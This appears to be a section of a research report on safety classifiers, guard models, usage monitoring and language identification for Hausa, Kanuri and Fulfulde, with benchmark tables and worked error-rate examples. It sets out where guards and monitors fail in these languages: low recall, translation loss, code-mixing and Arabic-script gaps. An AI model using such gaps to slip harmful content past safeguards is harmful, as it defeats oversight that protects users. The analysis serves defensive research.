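Cultural framing probably explains little of LoDNA's result, since the literal prompts scored almost as low as the localised ones. It matters more in TukaBench, where African settings increased harmful answers even in English. LoDNA has no English versions of its localised Hausa, Swahili or Amharic prompts, so it can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the language.

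The fourth test would be the most informative for Hausa, because it changes the safety training while leaving the model's general ability in the language mostly unchanged. None of these experiments included Kanuri or Fulfulde. For those languages, the first test should come before any measurement of refusal directions, because nobody has yet shown how well the models understand the prompts.

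## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

If a chat model doesn't refuse a harmful request in Hausa, a guard model can still block the request or the answer. A company can replace its guard without retraining the chat model, so the guard is an obvious place to fix a weakness in one language. Guards are also easier to test than refusals because they output a label, so nobody has to decide whether a garbled Hausa reply counts as a refusal. In published tests, though, most guards do worse in African languages than in English, and ordinary chat models are often better at screening prompts and answers.

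### From a message to a block

Guards label a text safe or unsafe, and many also name a category of harm, such as violence or fraud. The label is usually based on a score. A small classifier calculates a probability directly. A guard built on a language model writes the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score. The company sets a threshold and decides what to do with messages that score above it, such as blocking them or sending them to a slower check.

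A lower threshold catches more harm but flags more harmless text. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much this choice affects scores. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guards from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Strict mode treats such text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. On one English test, the largest version scores 91.4 F1 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on another it scores 68.8 and 81.3, because the two tests use different boundaries for what counts as harmful. Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven tests, using the better mode for each. A company screening real traffic has to pick one mode, and with either one the average would be about 86.

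Qwen3Guard is also an example of a guard built with little human labelling. Its training set has 1.19 million prompts and answers, many written by language models. To stop the guard from treating ordinary words as signs of danger, the developers paired unsafe prompts with safe ones that had almost the same wording. Chat models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the developers generated those with models that had not yet been safety-trained. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, which agreed well with a small set of human labels (F1 above 90).

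Thirteen languages make up about 95% of this training set, and Chinese and English alone account for nearly half. None of the thirteen is native to sub-Saharan Africa. Qwen Team describes the guard as supporting 119 languages and dialects, but the team translated its examples into only 15 additional languages, so the training set probably has no safety examples in about 100 of the 119. In those languages, the guard depends on the underlying Qwen3 model's proficiency in the language and on cross-lingual transfer.

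### Fixed categories or a written policy

Llama Guard (from Meta), ShieldGemma (from Google), PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard all have fixed categories. They learn from labelled examples and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, may never be trained on the policy behind the labels, so they infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. They are fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means retraining them. A company that wanted to add Nigerian exam fraud would need labelled examples of it, probably including some in Hausa if the guard were to work well in that language.

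Each time it runs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy and the text to check, both supplied by the developer, then writes out its reasoning and a conclusion. This is attractive for African languages because a developer can describe a local harm in a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of examples. But a written policy does not improve the model's ability to understand a message in Hausa, which it still needs to apply the policy correctly.

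OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. OpenAI's technical report on the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), includes a test in which it had to label each text under several policies at once, and one wrong label made the whole text count as wrong. The version with 120 billion parameters got 46.3% of texts right, the 20-billion version 43.6%, and the much larger GPT-5 43.2%.

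For its own products, OpenAI combines the two designs in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers flag messages that might be relevant, and an internal model called Safety Reasoner checks them against policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. As with Anthropic's probe, if the small classifiers miss a Hausa message, the more capable model never reviews it.

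### Which languages the guards support

The table shows the languages that each guard officially supports. The entries for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard come from their makers. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) gives the count for PolyGuard, and *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) gives the list for Llama Guard 3. "Unconfirmed" means that support is possible but not established.

| Guard | Languages supported | Hausa | Kanuri | Fulfulde |
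|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | No | No | No |
| PolyGuard | 17, none of them African | No | No | No |
| ShieldGemma | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No list; OpenAI tested 14 in chat | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
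| CREST | 100 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Commercial services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Official support for a language can be weak evidence that a classifier works well in it. The 14 languages officially supported by gpt-oss-safeguard come from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At its highest reasoning setting, the 120B version got 72.7% right in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba, compared with 80% to 85% in the other twelve. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't measure how well the model classifies text under a policy.

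CREST, a small guard from the firm Repello AI, is the only one in the table with published Hausa scores of its own. Bansal and Mishra sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them. They trained the guard on one or two high-resource languages from each group, 13 in all, including Swahili but not Hausa. Over six tests, the smaller version averages 79.1 F1 in Hausa and 83.7 in English, and the larger version averages 83.9 and 86.3.

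These gaps look small, but the averages hide a larger drop in recall. One of the six tests, StrongReject, consists only of harmful requests. A guard can't raise a false alarm on such a test, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall).

The smaller version's F1 on StrongReject falls from 98.2 in English to 86.4 in Hausa. By this formula, its recall falls from about 96% to 76%, so it misses about 24% of harmful requests in Hausa, compared with 4% in English. The larger version's misses rise from about 7% to 16%. Bansal and Mishra translated all the Hausa tests by machine, and they caution that this limits what the scores can show. On a dataset of naturally collected text about cultural harms, the larger version scored only 56.8.

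### UbuntuGuard's three conditions

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on conversations in ten African languages, including Hausa but not Kanuri or Fulfulde. The researchers started with questions that 155 health workers, lawyers and other professionals in six African countries had written to probe AI systems. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country and topic. Other models then wrote one short conversation in which the assistant followed the policy and one in which it broke a rule. The researchers translated the policies and conversations with Google Translate and discarded poor translations.

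Each guard judged whether the assistant had complied. The table gives F1 scores for three conditions, with the African-language results combined. "Plain" marks general-purpose models the researchers used as guards.

| Model | All English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
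| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B), reads a policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, reads a policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, reads a policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B, plain | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B, plain | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), plain | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B), plain | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

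The score of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B drops 12 points when the conversation changes from English to an African language but the policy stays in English. It drops another 7 points when the policy is translated too.

Llama Guard 3 scores badly even in English, at 50.2, but the test covers harms it wasn't trained to detect. In one published conversation about whether a young Nigerian should become a pastor, the assistant breaks the policy partly by suggesting that founding a ministry could be lucrative. A guard trained to detect violence, crime and similar harms wouldn't be expected to flag that advice. The English score therefore reflects this mismatch as well as any weakness in the model, and only the further fall to 37.6 is much evidence of the effect of language.

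About half of the conversations break their policy, so a guard that flagged every conversation without judging any of them would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67. Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score below that in all three conditions, and so does gpt-oss-safeguard 120B once the policy is translated. Its F1 of 52 on an evenly divided test means that it missed at least 30% of the violations, or as many as 65% if it raised no false alarms.

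Hausa made up 278 of the 2,307 African-language test items, but the combined scores don't show how well the classifiers did in Hausa. Difficulty varied between languages. When both the prompt and the answer were translated, a selection of models misclassified 24% of the Swahili conversations and 44% of the Nyanja ones, though the Nyanja test had only 39 items.

### Why translating the policy can hurt

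Because a policy consists of conditions and exceptions, a small translation error can reverse a rule. If a translator drops a "never", the guard will enforce the opposite of what the company wanted. Policies also seem harder to translate than conversations. Before Abdullahi and colleagues removed poor translations, the Hausa conversations had an average quality score of 93.3 out of 100, while the Hausa policies averaged 66.4. The filter kept pairs in which both texts scored above 70, so some of the remaining policies could still have contained errors.

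Another likely cause is that none of the tested models was trained on African-language policies paired with conversations. When the policy is translated, the guard has to process two texts rather than one in a language it handles poorly, and then compare them. But DynaGuard gained almost 8 points with translated policies and Qwen3Guard almost 12, perhaps because some models compare texts more easily when both are in the same language.

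The drop of nearly 30 points for gpt-oss-safeguard 120B is harder to explain. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training on English patterns made the larger model less flexible in African languages. But the plain 120B model, which didn't have that extra training, also lost about 16 points. At 20B, the safeguard and plain versions lost similar amounts, 7 and 6 points. The extra safety training can therefore account for perhaps half of the drop at 120B.

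Poorer knowledge of African languages is an unlikely cause, because the 120B version did better than the 20B version in Swahili and Yoruba on OpenAI's knowledge test. The cause could be more mundane, such as answers in a format the scoring program didn't recognise. Reading a sample of the model's wrong answers would probably settle the question.

The simplest option for a company that already writes its policies in English is to leave them in English. Both gpt-oss-safeguard versions and the best plain models did better with English policies. However, Hausa speakers would find it harder to check the rules that apply to them, so a company might give the guard model the English text and publish a Hausa translation for people.

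### AfriGuard's paired prompts

UbuntuGuard tests whether an assistant followed a policy. AfriGuard, the dataset that Azime and colleagues also used to study refusals, has the simpler task of deciding whether a prompt is safe. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Each scenario is set in a particular country and comes with two safe and two unsafe prompts. For example, a scenario about fake fundraising for refugees includes a safe prompt about how to register a charity. A guard that reacted only to the topic would therefore get half the prompts wrong.

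The Hausa test set contains 996 prompts from 249 scenarios. As with AfriGuard's replies, Grok 3 wrote the prompts in English, Google Translate translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Three native speakers per language then labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. In Hausa, all three agreed on 99% of the prompts.

Agreement is this high partly because of the study's design. The researchers asked Grok 3 for harmless prompts and for highly dangerous or illegal ones, which left few borderline cases. They also asked annotators to review their labels where agreement was relatively low. Real Hausa messages would be messier, with slang, spelling mistakes and requests whose purpose is unclear. Prompts first written in English may also keep English sentence patterns, which would make them easier to classify for a guard trained mostly in English.

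Even on this fairly easy test, nearly half of the guards score 53.1 F1 or below in the African languages. Azime and colleagues use a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels according to how common each label is. On an evenly divided test, calling everything safe would score 33 and guessing at random would score about 50, so a guard at 53.1 is barely better than chance. The scores are not comparable with UbuntuGuard's, where flagging everything scores 67.

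The Llama Guard models and WildGuard, an open guard built for English, tend to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards more often flag harmless ones. A company would notice wrongly flagged prompts sooner, because Hausa speakers whose ordinary questions are blocked can complain, but someone who gets a harmful prompt through has no reason to report it.

Some of ShieldGemma's weakness has little to do with African languages. Its 9-billion-parameter version scores 53.1 on AfriGuard and beats the 27-billion version. Qwen Team found the same pattern in English, where the smaller version averaged 70.4 over seven tests of prompts and the larger one 70.0, both well below Llama Guard 3 at 79.4.

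General-purpose models do considerably better on AfriGuard than dedicated guards. Commercial models mostly score high and make few errors of either kind, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash does about 15 points worse in the African languages than in English. The best open model, which has extra training on African languages, scores 90.6. These scores and UbuntuGuard's results suggest that knowing the language matters more than specialised safety training. Dedicated guards are attractive because they are small and cheap, but a small model trained mostly on English probably knows little Hausa.

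### Naming the kind of harm

A company may respond differently to fraud, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, so it often needs a category as well as a safe-or-unsafe label. AfriGuard has ten categories, and no model handles them well in African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 average an F1 of 54 across the categories, while the dedicated guard models average 33 at most, and many average below 10.

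Scores vary greatly by category. Claude Opus 5 scores 85 on intellectual property violations. No model scores above 17 on "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, or above 33 on "systemic risks", such as infrastructure sabotage. Azime and colleagues included these two categories partly because African policy papers emphasise them, whereas English safety tests seldom do.

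Unfamiliar categories explain part of the failure. Meta trained Llama Guard on its own categories, and Google did the same with ShieldGemma, so neither model was trained to sort prompts into AfriGuard's ten. Those ten also overlap. For example, a fake charity appeal is both a crime and a deception, and annotators had to choose the most obvious violation. They still agreed unanimously on 97% of prompts on average, but they had written guidelines and training. Low category scores are therefore weaker evidence that a classifier handles Hausa poorly than low scores on labeling prompts safe or unsafe.

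### A guard with 270 million parameters

Azime and colleagues also built small guard models from AfroXLMR, a 270-million-parameter model adapted to African languages. They trained one to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones and another to name the category. The training data combined AfriGuard's prompts in ten African languages and English with a larger, English-only set of scenarios from 40 countries.

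On AfriGuard's test, the small guard models were competitive with models up to about 30 times their size, including ShieldGemma 9B. They still did better in English than in the African languages. Their main advantage is cost, because they can check every message on modest hardware, which matters to a Nigerian start-up with little computing power.

The comparison favours the small guards in two ways. ShieldGemma 9B performs close to chance on the African-language prompts, so matching it would mean little. The small guards were also trained on prompts written by Grok 3 and translated by Google Translate, and the test prompts were made the same way, so they shared the training prompts' style even though the scenarios were new. A fairer trial would use Hausa messages written by people, or at least another dataset such as TukaBench.

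Judging by the small guard models, though, about a thousand labelled prompts per language may be enough to start with. AfriGuard has 948 training prompts in Hausa. If results on naturally written Hausa were reasonable, a company could add a similar number in Kanuri at little cost.

### A hypothetical 100,000 messages

F1 scores don't show how many people a guard affects. Suppose a company screens 100,000 Hausa messages, 1,000 of them harmful. The recall and false-alarm rates below are invented for illustration. The English row shows how the same guard would handle 100,000 English messages with the same number of harmful ones.

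| Setting | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | Harm caught | Harm missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, standard threshold | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 990 |
| Hausa, standard threshold | 60% | 3% | 600 | 400 | 2,970 |
| Hausa, lower threshold | 85% | 10% | 850 | 150 | 9,900 |
| Hausa, higher threshold | 35% | 0.5% | 350 | 650 | 495 |

At the standard threshold, the guard misses four times as many harmful messages in Hausa as in English and wrongly blocks three times as many harmless ones. It blocks 2,970 legitimate requests in Hausa, about five for each harmful message it catches. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses to 150, close to the English figure, but wrongly blocks one harmless message in ten. Raising it lets most legitimate users through, but also nearly two thirds of the harmful messages. No threshold makes the guard work as well in Hausa as in English,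 because it is worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless messages in Hausa.

Suppose the company uses the lower threshold only to select messages for a second check by a slower model, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. The slower model would receive 850 harmful messages and 9,900 harmless ones, about 11% of the traffic. If it flagged 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, the company would catch 680 harmful messages and wrongly block 495 harmless ones. It would catch almost twice as many harmful messages as with the higher threshold while wrongly blocking the same number of harmless ones.

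This calculation assumes that the slower model does equally well on the messages the first guard sends to it. If both models misread the same Hausa expressions, the gain would be smaller. The slower model also can't catch the 150 harmful messages that the first guard let through.

### Translating into English first

A company can translate each message into English and screen it with its existing classifier instead of building one for Hausa. This extends coverage to every language with a working translation system and leaves the company with only one classifier to maintain. The policy can also stay in English.

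*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, provides the best evidence for translating text before classifying it. The study tested toxic-language classifiers on human-written, human-labelled posts and comments in 17 languages. When no classifier had been trained on similar data in the language, translating first beat direct classification in 13 of 16 languages. When one had, translating first still did better in three of seven.

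The 13 wins for translation come from picking the best combination of translator and classifier, and the best direct classifier, after seeing the results. Translation had more combinations to pick from, and so more chances to come out ahead. With the same classifier on both sides, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the advantage seems real. But it was smaller in languages that have less text online and poorer translation, as most African languages do. Amharic was the only African language in the study, which tested toxic comments rather than requests for dangerous help.

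Upadhayay and Behzadan built X-Guard, a guard for 132 languages that translates each message into English with one model and classifies the translation with another. Its accuracy was 97.2% in English but 70.4% across all the languages, and the researchers traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. French was among the weaker languages at 70.4%, compared with 87.2% for Llama Guard 3, which classifies French text without translating it. In Hindi, X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard 3, with 85.0% compared with 72.8%.

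The French result suggests that X-Guard's translator is a large part of the problem. Upadhayay and Behzadan extended a model that covered about 50 languages, but not Hausa, using roughly a million examples, fewer than 8,000 per language. Its translations were much worse in the added languages. A modern commercial translator would probably do considerably better in Hausa, so X-Guard is a poor guide to what translation could achieve there.

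UbuntuGuard gives a rough upper limit on the gain from translation. Its English conversations are the originals, and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scores about 12 points higher on them than on the African-language versions with an English policy. Real gains would be smaller, since no translator is perfect. Tests that start from English text also overstate how well translation works, because Hausa that Google Translate produced from English is easier to turn back into English than a sentence a teenager in Kano typed, with English words mixed in and plain letters in place of the hooked ones.

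Translation can also remove meaning the guard needs. Slurs and taboo expressions often have no English equivalent, and a literal translation may look harmless. HumAngle's example *hijrah* would probably become "migration". That might keep the guard from wrongly flagging a religious teacher's message, but it would also hide a clue in a recruiter's.

Language models with safety training may refuse to translate toxic text, in which case the classifier receives the refusal instead of the message. *Translate, then Detect* reports that extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested, but improved classification mainly in languages with plenty of data and could make it worse in the others. A company can detect a refusal and send the message elsewhere, but it has no such signal when a translation is fluent and wrong.

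Translation delay is a smaller problem for prompts than for answers. Translating a short prompt adds one more model call before the chat model starts to reply. Answers are harder to translate and check in time because users see them as the model writes. Qwen3Guard has a version that checks an answer token by token, but translation usually requires a full phrase or sentence. The company would have to hold back each sentence until it had been translated and checked, or let users see it before the check.

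For Hausa, translating text before screening it is a sensible first step, especially for a company whose current guard supports only a few high-resource languages. The company could also run a multilingual guard on the original text and send disagreements to a slower model. The two methods would fail for partly different reasons, so each could catch some of the other's misses. These studies report no results for either method in Kanuri or Fulfulde, and a company would first have to find out whether its translator can handle ordinary sentences in those languages.

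## Monitoring use after release

A guard model classifies each message or exchange separately, so it can't detect that dozens of accounts are asking for the same thing. Monitoring can detect such patterns by comparing conversations across accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. The system once found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

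Monitoring could make up for some of what a weak Hausa filter misses, because someone who keeps sending harmful requests gives the filter several chances to catch one. But false alarms also add up as a user sends more messages. Suppose a company reviews every account with three flagged messages in a month, and its filter has the invented error rates from the earlier example of 100,000 messages.

| | English | Hausa |
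|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of review after 5 harmful messages | 99% | 68% |
| Chance of review after 100 harmless messages | 8% | 58% |

The filter raises three times as many false alarms in Hausa, but an innocent Hausa speaker is seven times as likely to face a review. The calculation optimistically treats each flag as independent. A filter that doesn't recognise a Hausa word for a weapon may miss all five harmful messages, and a pharmacist who asks about overdoses every day will be flagged much more often than the average user.

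### From conversations to accounts

In Clio, a language model summarises each conversation and records attributes such as its language. A second model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm groups similar embeddings into clusters, and a language model titles each cluster so that staff can browse them. In 2024 the whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so computing costs are a poor reason to leave out small languages.

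How well the model understands Hausa matters most at the first step, when it summarizes each conversation, because the clustering uses the summary, not the original text. If the summaries are accurate and in English, a fraud in Hausa can end up in the same cluster as the same fraud in English, even if the original messages share no words. If the model writes only that someone asked about money, the conversation will probably be grouped with harmless ones.

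Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuited to finding rare behaviour, since it looks for patterns across many conversations. Kanuri speakers presumably make up a tiny part of Claude's traffic, so a campaign in Kanuri might be too small to form its own cluster.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated fairly well (0.71), but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method only finds errors on which Claude and the classifiers disagree, so it would miss an error if both misread the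 same Hausa idiom.

When a cluster looks suspicious, a small group of authorised staff can trace it to individual accounts and read the conversations. In 2024 Anthropic took no automatic action against users on the basis of clusters alone.

### What Clio's accuracy figures cover

To test Clio in different languages, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 harmless conversations on 20 topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 95.4% of the English conversations to the right topic and 92.7% of the Georgian ones, the lowest score. The only tested language native to sub-Saharan Africa was Afrikaans, at 93.7%. Anthropic's paper gives no figures for Hausa, Kanuri or Fulfulde.

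Even for the 15 languages, the test was fairly easy. Claude wrote the conversations, so they contained only Georgian or Afrikaans that Claude can produce. The topics were also broad, and a model can tell financial planning from theology by recognising a few words, which is much easier than telling a religious question from recruitment. Accuracy was 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful topics, but the breakdown by language does not include that set.

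Staff also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate, but the paper again gives no separate figures by language. Clio ran on Claude 3 models at the time, and newer models probably summarise Hausa better, given the gains between model generations in TukaBench. The paper reports no error rates for staff decisions, bans or appeals in any language.

### Identifying the language

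A company needs to know which language a conversation is in to send it to the right translator or reviewer, and to check whether monitoring works as well in Hausa as in English. Dedicated tools identify the language quickly and with little compute, often by analyzing short sequences of letters.

*An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2023) presents such a tool, OpenLID, trained on 201 languages and tested on 1,012 professionally translated sentences per language. The last column is calculated from the paper's F1 scores and false positive rates.

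| Language and script | Lines of training text | F1 | Sentences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Latin | 347,741 | 98.9 | 100% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde, Latin | 14,419 | 98.7 | 97% |
| Central Kanuri, Latin | 6,256 | 99.9 | over 99% |
| Central Kanuri, Arabic | 6,196 | 70.2 | 54% |

OpenLID missed nearly half of the sentences in Arabic-script Kanuri. These misses account for its entire loss of F1 on the language in that script, because it never labelled another language as Arabic-script Kanuri. An older tool from Meta's No Language Left Behind project scored almost the same. Kanuri speakers wrote in Ajami (Arabic script) for at least 400 years before the modern Latin spelling, mainly in religious and court settings, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025). Monitors most need to distinguish teaching from incitement in religious texts.

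Language identification tools may lack a correct label for Hausa and Fulfulde in Arabic script. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) lists both languages only in Latin script. *AfroLID* (2022), a tool for African languages, tends to label Arabic-script Fulfulde as one of the varieties written in Latin script.

The near-perfect scores for Latin script can also be misleading, because each language made up an equal share of the test. OpenLID recognised every Hausa sentence but also labelled about 22 sentences in other languages as Hausa, roughly 109 per million. At that rate, if only 100 of a million real messages were in Hausa, more than half of the messages labelled Hausa would be in other languages. The true number of false labels could be lower, since most traffic is in languages such as English that the tool may rarely mistake for Hausa. Still, a company that used these labels to calculate its error rate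 for Hausa could be including messages in other languages.

Closely related languages cause more lasting confusion. Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AfroScope*, trained tools on 640 African languages and found that varieties of Fulfulde were among those most often mistaken for each other. Adding a second step to separate similar languages raised F1 for Adamawa Fulfulde from 92.3 to 96.6. When a tool doesn't cover a language, it tends to choose the closest relative it does cover. A reviewer who understands both varieties may not mind the wrong label, but the company's records would show good coverage of one variety and no users of the other.

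Clio instead has a language model name the language, which may be a poor choice for Africa's smaller languages. On a sample of AfroScope's test covering all 640 languages, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.4 F1 and GPT-5.4 mini 45.3, compared with 97.7 for one of the dedicated tools. The comparison favours that tool because Kwon and colleagues trained it on text from the same collection. GlotLID, an older tool, scored 69.1, but it has part of the same advantage because its training data was one of the collection's sources. These averages are a poor guide to how well the chat models identify Hausa, which is far more common in their training data than most of the 640.

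Users write less formally than professional translators, and language identification is less accurate on informal text. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) found that GlotLID's F1 fell from 95.7 on professional translations to 71.8 on tweets, counting only the languages it supports. The tweets were in a few better-resourced languages, so the result is only a rough guide to Hausa.

The tools did much worse on sentences that mixed two languages. Ojo and colleagues counted how often each tool's two most likely languages were both right. The best result was 16%, for Basque and Spanish, and most were close to zero. The tools often identified one of the two languages, with a bias towards dominant languages such as English. No pair included Hausa, but if the same bias applies, the tools would label many Hausa–English conversations as English, and those conversations would never reach a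 Hausa-speaking reviewer.

### When nobody checks the Hausa

TikTok offers a precedent, although it hosts public videos and is not a chatbot. HumAngle's *How TikTok Fuels a New Wave of WhatsApp Scams in Hausa Language* describes scam videos aimed at Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria, where many people are out of work and have little experience of online fraud. HumAngle blames the lack of Hausa-language moderation, which it says jihadists exploited before the scammers did. TikTok also accepted paid promotions for such videos, against its own policies.

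TikTok's head of trust and safety, whom the article quotes, said that automated systems find and take down over 85% of the content TikTok removes for breaking its rules, and that 99% of that content comes down before anyone reports it. Both figures are shares of what TikTok removed, so a Hausa scam that nobody catches affects neither, and both could stay this high with no Hausa moderation at all. If an AI company published only the number of accounts it had banned, readers likewise couldn't tell how much misuse it had missed.

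Harm that a classifier misses may be even harder to notice on a chatbot than on a video platform. Anyone who sees a scam video can report it, but often the only person who sees a harmful answer is the one who asked for it. User reports are therefore a weaker backup for chatbot classifiers that can't process Hausa.

Social media companies have also struggled to keep reviewers who know African languages. In January 2023, more than 200 content moderators in Nairobi lost their jobs at Sama, a contractor for Meta, and Hausa and Zulu reviewers were particularly affected, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) found that Meta required its Kiswahili moderators to also review English posts from outside Africa, so employing reviewers who know a language doesn't guarantee that they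 spend their time on it. People interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which covered Swahili and three other languages, said that companies lack an economic incentive to hire qualified moderators for such languages.

AI companies could face the same incentive, with even fewer Kanuri conversations to justify hiring someone who speaks the language. A reviewer could use machine translation instead, since Google Translate added Kanuri in 2024. But if the summarising model and the translator make the same mistake, the reviewer will confirm it.

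### False alarms in a conflict area

HumAngle has reported that armed groups around Lake Chad tax local people, and that kidnappers in north-western Nigeria began demanding ransoms in CFA francs after the country's cashless policy made naira scarce. A trader who asks a chatbot about one of these taxes, or a family that asks how to get CFA francs quickly, could look to an outside reviewer like someone financing terrorism. An appeal might not help much, because the user would have to explain the payment to a foreign company, perhaps through machine translation, and would create a written record of it.

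Such records could endanger users if security forces or armed groups obtained them. HumAngle's investigations have exposed mass arbitrary detentions, and security forces might treat a flagged conversation about Boko Haram as evidence against the user. Armed groups could use the same record to identify an informant. Neither HumAngle nor Tamkin and colleagues report a case in which chatbot monitoring led to an arrest or an attack.

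When Clio is used for general research on how people use Claude, it leaves personal details out of summaries, drops clusters that come from too few accounts, and removes any cluster whose description could identify a person or a small village. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the conversations contained private information, but none of the final cluster descriptions did. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies ways to extract private information from this kind of output, which is a reason not to treat these protections as a guarantee.

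When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, because the purpose is to find the accounts responsible. It instead limits who can see the results. Clio does not support analysis by location, but it does record language, and a conversation in Kanuri probably comes from someone with ties to the Lake Chad region. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the more general risk that combined data could expose a community without naming anyone in it.

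Limiting access also makes it harder to find a reviewer who understands the conversation. A small authorised team is less likely to include a Kanuri speaker, and hiring one in Maiduguri would put someone with access to sensitive records within reach of the security forces and the armed groups. A Kanuri speaker living abroad would be harder to pressure, but perhaps less familiar with current slang and events. CDT (2025) describes a similar trade-off in social media policy, where uniform global rules help keep governments from interfering but ignore local language and culture.

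## Data for building and testing safeguards

A developer building a guard model for Hausa first needs plenty of ordinary Hausa text to teach the underlying model the language. The developer also needs labelled examples of harmful messages and of similar but harmless ones to train the guard, and refusals in natural Hausa to train the chat model. Some examples must be held back for testing, preferably ones that other people wrote, because test examples from the same source as the training data make a guard look better than it is.

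Hausa has at least a little ordinary text, translated text and safety data. Kanuri and Fulfulde have some ordinary text and a few thousand translated sentences, but apparently no safety data.

### What exists for the three languages

Most ordinary text comes from the web. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes HPLT v2, a collection of cleaned web text in 193 languages. For FLORES-200, a standard translation test, translators put the same English sentences into about 200 languages. Its public part has 2,009 sentences per language, and Samil and Adelani translated the same number to add Sudanese Arabic in *Sudanese-Flores*. AfriHate is a set of tweets in African languages, labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. The AfriHate figures for Hausa below come from *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha,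 Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), an audit of safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French.

| Kind of data | Hausa | Kanuri | Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (HPLT v2) | 152.6 million words | 2.4 million in Latin script, 0.26 million in Arabic script | 5.1 million (Nigerian Fulfulde) |
| Translated sentences (FLORES-200) | 2,009 | 2,009 in each script | 2,009 (Nigerian Fulfulde) |
| Hate speech (AfriHate) | 6,644 tweets | None found | None found |
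| Safety examples for training | AfriGuard, 948 prompts; UbuntuGuard, 1,656 conversations | None found | None found |
| Refusals in the language | AfriGuard, about 980 | None found | None found |
| Safety tests | AfriGuard, 996 prompts; TukaBench, 986; UbuntuGuard, 278 conversations; HausaSafety, 240 prompts; LSR, 14 | None found | None found |

AfriGuard-XL is the larger set that Azime and colleagues used to train their small guards. They write in one place that it covers more than 40 African language varieties, but their technical appendix describes it as English-only. Its prompts could help a guard recognise a type of fraud common in Chad, but would not help it understand a Kanuri sentence about that fraud.

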